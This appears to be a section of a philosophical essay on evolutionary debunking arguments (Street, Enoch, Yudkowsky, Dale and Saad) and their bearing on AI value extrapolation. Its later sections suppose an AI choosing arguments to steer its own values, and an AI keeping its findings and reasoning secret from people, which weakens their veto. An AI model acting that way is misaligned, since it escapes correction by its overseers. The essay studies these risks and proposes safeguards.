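The villager's calculation assumed that there is a fact about whether eating the root is wrong. *Realists* about value hold that some such facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists cannot explain how these facts are related to our evolutionary history. Her argument goes roughly like this:

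1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If some things are valuable independently of our attitudes, this influence either is related to those independent truths or is not.
3. If it isn't, most of our values are probably mistaken, barring an incredible coincidence.
4. If it is, selection must have favoured ancestors who grasped the truths.
5. Science offers a better explanation of why selection favoured the values it did.
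6. So realists have no satisfactory account of the relation.

As evidence for the first premise, Street points out that people almost everywhere think survival is worth pursuing, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. They could have valued the opposite, but creatures that did would have left few descendants. She thinks selection influenced tendencies simpler than moral judgement, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and that human versions of these influenced the judgements people make. She doesn't claim that genes contain the judgements themselves. If we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own, our considered morality would probably be different. She accepts that these evolutionary claims are speculative and that her argument depends on them.

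To illustrate the third premise, she compares a realist who denies any relation to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides set the boat's course, so that it could arrive only by luck.

The other option is what Street calls the *tracking account*. On this account, for example, ancestors who saw the truth that kindness deserves repayment did better because they saw it. Street prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which they did better because feeling that kindness deserves repayment led them to repay it, which brought them more help. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. It is also clearer, since noticing an independent moral truth has no obvious use, unlike noticing a predator. And it explains values that many people now reject, such as caring less about outsiders, without implying that outsiders really matter less.

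Street adds that any cause raises the same problem as evolution if it has influenced enough of our values and if the best explanation of its influence doesn't mention moral truth. The plough probably fails the first condition, since a realist could admit that it distorted people's views about women's work and still trust most other moral judgements.

### How realists reply

Realists can answer that people have spent thousands of years using reflection to correct their evolved tendencies. Street agrees that reflection has changed our values a great deal. But people can reflect on a value only by relying on other values, and if selection has distorted the whole set, they are using mistaken values to correct each other.

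Another reply treats moral insight as a by-product of intelligence. Our ancestors had no use for astrophysics, yet selection gave them abilities that let their descendants do it. Street thinks that grasping independent moral truths would take a highly specialised faculty, which is as unlikely as an eye to arise by accident. This seems hasty, because astrophysicists have no special faculty for studying stars. However, they can check their theories against observations, and it is hard to say what moral realists could check theirs against except the moral judgements whose reliability is in doubt.

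David Enoch, the critic of idealised desires, has defended realism with a *third-factor explanation*, which assumes that survival is good. Selection made people value survival because valuing it helped them survive, so their belief is true even though selection didn't track its truth. This makes the match between evolved beliefs and true ones look like much less of a coincidence. But selection would have led us to think survival is good whether or not it was. A realist can reply that we also have to rely on our eyes to explain why eyesight is reliable. That may be enough for someone to keep a belief they already trust, but it gives an undecided AI little reason to start trusting it.

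Some realists hold that moral facts are ordinary natural facts, which our ancestors could have detected as they detected cliffs and fires. Street replies that we would have to use our existing moral judgements to find out *which* natural facts they are, so her dilemma still applies. She exempts Railton because she counts him as an antirealist, since on his theory, if a fully informed Ann stopped wanting herself to care about living long, a long life would no longer be part of her good.

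Street questions whether pain is bad whatever we think of it, though it may seem the clearest example of such a thing. She cites some patients who, after certain drugs or surgery, report the same sensation as before but say it no longer bothers them. It is hard to see why that sensation is bad for them, if it still counts as pain. If pain must instead be a sensation that the sufferer dislikes, its badness depends partly on the sufferer's attitude.

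### Values that need no independent support

Street thinks things are valuable because creatures value them. On one version of this view, which she uses as an illustration, people have a reason to do something if they would still judge that they had it after testing all their evaluative judgements against one another. Breaking a bone is then bad because we dislike it and our other values give us no reason to stop disliking it. Natural selection explains why we started disliking it, but it did not have to track any value independent of our attitudes.

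People's moral judgements can still be wrong on this view. A man who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that judgement after comparing it with everything else he values. A villager who learns that rivalry produced the root taboo should ask whether her other values condemn it, rather than whether rivalry is a reliable guide to moral truth. The view suits an extrapolation procedure well, because such a procedure can study people's values more easily than truths independent of them. The drawback is that a villager whose whole outlook approves of spite makes no mistake by keeping a spiteful taboo.

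Dale and Saad doubt that the view that value depends on our attitudes protects all our values from debunking. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up that belief if she knew certain facts about how humans evolved. If what is wrong for her depends on what she would believe with full information, those facts count against her present view without any appeal to an independent moral truth. They also point out that the attitude-dependent view is itself a theory, and evolution may have biased the people who find it plausible.

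### An AI that hears the argument

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments would mean for aligning AI with human values, without claiming that the arguments succeed. Some are *global* and target all moral beliefs, while others are *local* and target a few, such as the desire for retribution or the view that humans matter more than other animals. A global argument would leave designers with no values to aim for. Telling the AI to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because the decision to do so would also rest on a value judgement. Local arguments are more plausible and would still affect the design. If the AI's goal is to do what people want, for example, people may want it to disregard values that turn out to have a bad origin.

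Even a bad argument could be dangerous if an AI acted on it. An AI might correctly learn to distrust contempt for other species because it comes from tribal instincts, then decide that affection for friends and family comes from the same instincts and discard that too. It might also apply the argument to its own values, since they came from humans, who often influence others for reasons that have nothing to do with truth.

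Designers could try to keep debunking arguments away from an AI. Dale and Saad think this would probably fail, because the arguments' premises are scattered through ordinary science and philosophy. An AI that noticed the omission might also reason that people would suppress such arguments only if the arguments justified changing its values. Training an AI to respond well to these arguments is difficult too, because experts disagree about the right responses and so cannot supply many agreed examples. Dale and Saad suggest training AI systems to ask a human before taking any high-stakes action.

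Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little. They argue that a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while a correct one would not make a dangerous AI safe, and that people can fix a value later if the AI lets them. This is persuasive for irreversible decisions, but a bad value does harm until someone fixes it. Dale and Saad accept that their preference for inaction wouldn't suit some situations, such as driving on a motorway.

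They also propose a parliament of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. In their example, designers instruct three copies of the language model GPT-4 to reason as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a believer in common-sense morality. The copies receive made-up evidence that our belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin unconnected to moral truth. They then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. The parliament passes the test if at least one copy votes against the killing.

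A parliament like this would help most if its members made different mistakes. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that AI systems can absorb evolved moral patterns because those patterns are present throughout human writing. Three copies of one model, trained on the same text, might therefore share the bias that matters most and vote unanimously because of it.

### The rule with no stopping point

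Yudkowsky's 2001 design includes a rule for judging values by their history, the *rule of derivative validity*: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." By this rule, an elder's verdict that comes from a factual mistake deserves no more respect than the mistake. If radiation flips a bit in an AI's memory and gives it a new goal, the AI has no reason to respect that goal. He thought the rule was a very deep part of human thinking and explained why people dislike circular arguments and look for a meaning of life.

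Yudkowsky also admitted that the rule has no stopping point. The villagers' concern for health came partly from their parents, whose concern came partly from natural selection, which began with chemicals that valued nothing. If effects can't be more valid than their causes, nothing anyone values is valid. He reasoned that the early universe contained no valid causes and today's universe does, so at some point an invalid cause must have had a valid effect.

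Yudkowsky responded by applying the rule to itself. If it discredits every value, it also discredits whatever made it seem worth following. This is a good argument against using the rule to throw out everything, but it doesn't establish how far to apply it, and Yudkowsky admitted he was "slightly shaky" on that part. In place of a first valid cause, he proposed *renormalization*, which means using one's whole outlook to judge each of its parts and its history.

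Judging values by standards that came from the same processes as the values sounds circular. Yudkowsky replies that some circular arguments are worse than others. "Obey the elders, because the elders say so" would work just as well for another group's elders, or for elders who said the opposite. In a large network of principles that support and check one another, an arbitrary addition should conflict with many of the others, and an extrapolating AI can remove it. He wanted the AI to apply extra scrutiny to any moral statement that could justify itself.

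This should work well for isolated errors, but not for an error that most of the network shares. If nine out of ten of a village's principles came from hostility to its rivals, the tenth would look like the arbitrary one, and the AI might delete the only principle that could have corrected the others. Comparing villages with separate histories would expose a local bias like this, but not an evolved bias like the one Yudkowsky's programmers might share.

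How much this matters depends on whether Street or the realists are right. If moral truths exist independently of our attitudes, an outlook can meet all of its own standards and still be wrong about everything. Otherwise, there is nothing outside the outlook for it to get wrong, and no one could ask for more than self-examination. Yudkowsky allowed for both possibilities. Though people might wish for a meaning of life that they could explain "to a rock", he conceded that his method would not persuade a mind that started with no values, and he noted that human philosophers have never managed anything better.

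### Two people who learn the same facts

Railton's question about whether the order in which someone learns the facts matters also arises when people judge their values by standards that are among those values. Suppose a villager distrusts any value that came from spite and any value that a ruler promoted for his own benefit. She doesn't know that a chief once promoted the standard against spite because feuds were reducing his taxes, or that her ancestors adopted the standard against rulers purely to spite him.

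| What she learns first | What she drops | What happens when she learns the other fact |
|---|---|---|
| The chief promoted the standard against spite | The standard against spite | She keeps the standard against rulers, because she no longer minds that it came from spite |
| Spite produced the standard against rulers | The standard against rulers | She keeps the standard against spite, because she no longer minds that it served the chief |

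In both cases she ends up with the same information, and the standard she is left with meets its own criteria. But in the first case she would not object to a root taboo that came from spite, while in the second she would reject it.

An extrapolation procedure could keep all her original standards until it had gathered every fact. It would then find that each standard gives grounds for rejecting the other, and would have to drop one, drop both or give each less weight. This doesn't settle which to choose, but it reveals a conflict that learning the facts one at a time would hide. Yudkowsky faced a similar choice when he revised his own philosophy. He had to decide whether the mere possibility of an objective morality overrode every other basis for his values, or whether both could count. He said that the order in which such considerations depend on one another can matter a great deal, and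 he wasn't sure whether a general rule should settle such cases.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to remove the problem. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

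An AI that could choose the order in which it considered debunking arguments could steer its own values. Dale and Saad worry that it might look for the arguments most likely to move its values in a direction it already preferred. Even if each change were defensible, together they could be disastrous. For instance, if each argument left intact 95% of the original values that remained, only about 36% would be left after twenty arguments.

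### When people find out

So far the villagers' values have not changed while somebody investigated them, but people can change when they are told about themselves. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a *looping effect*. A psychiatric diagnosis can change how patients see themselves and behave, whereas calling something a quark doesn't change the quark. The patients' new behaviour may then change what psychiatrists know about the condition, and even how they define it. Hacking's examples included multiple personality.

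Suppose an AI works out that 60% of villagers would keep the root taboo if nobody discussed it, and announces this figure along with the story of the quarrel. The story puts some people off the taboo, and others follow what they think the majority will do. Let the share who keep the taboo be (20 + 0.5*x*)% when the AI announces *x*%. Announcing 60% then produces 50%, and announcing 50% produces 45%. Only an announcement of 40% comes true. An AI could find that figure in advance if it understood how the villagers react to forecasts. But the figure would describe what they do after hearing the AI, and a different announcement would have changed how many kept the taboo.

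Some processes, perhaps including kin detection, probably change very little when people learn about them. The aversion that kin detection produces seems to depend little on what people believe. Other practices may work only while people don't think about their effects. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote that Hopi rain ceremonies may also hold the group together by gathering its scattered members. People who came only for that purpose might find the ceremony less moving, and might stop coming.

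A procedure therefore has to extrapolate either people who know about the process or people who don't. If extrapolation means working out what people would want if they knew more, leaving out knowledge of the process would be arbitrary. But informed people may not be good models of how everyone else should live. Railton's distinction between what an informed adviser wants for herself and what she wants her actual self to want helps here. Suppose that 90% of villagers would attend a ceremony if nobody explained its social function, but only 40% would if somebody did. Suppose also that 75% of the informed villagers would prefer to live in a village where everyone still came. A procedure that copied the informed villagers' behaviour would abandon the ceremony, while one that followed their advice would keep it and leave its function unexplained.

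That advice could easily be self-serving. Villagers who understood a taboo might want others to remain ignorant because the taboo gave the informed villagers the best food. A procedure could test for this by having them choose without knowing whether they would be informed or ignorant. It should also include asking what they would think if they later learned that somebody had kept the explanation from them, since many people would give up a pleasant ceremony to avoid being managed.

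### Acting on an undisclosed finding

Moral philosophers have long disagreed about whether a good rule must be one that people could openly accept. Henry Sidgwick thought it might sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend in public. John Rawls required that everyone in a just society be able to know the principles that govern it. pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness are closer to Rawls, since they suggest that a developed society should try to learn where its values came from so that it can choose them deliberately. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal is closer to Sidgwick, since the AI would keep its reasoning to itself for people's own good.

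Secrecy is a particular problem when the finding is about a hidden process, because the villagers are best placed to notice that the AI has misunderstood them, and they can't object to an explanation they have never heard. Dale and Saad suggest that humans could have a veto over an AI parliament's decisions, but a veto is much less useful if the people who hold it don't know the reason for the decision. The AI may also be wrong about how badly people would take the news.

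Often the AI could act without settling the question. If it found that the root was poisonous and that the taboo was about to collapse, it could warn people about the poison without mentioning the old quarrel. It could also explain its finding to a few villagers first and see how they reacted, though they might tell everybody else. When a finding is at a great distance, in Yudkowsky's sense, the AI could at least avoid irreversible actions while it tried to explain.

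Medical trials offer a model for the remaining cases. Patients agree beforehand not to know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, and researchers can tell them when the trial is over. The villagers could decide in advance what kinds of finding the AI may withhold, for how long, and which kinds it must report immediately. They could do this fairly well for secrets they can imagine, such as an embarrassing ancestor. Agreeing in advance would be much harder if the finding were a process that nobody suspects, because they wouldn't know what they were agreeing not to hear.
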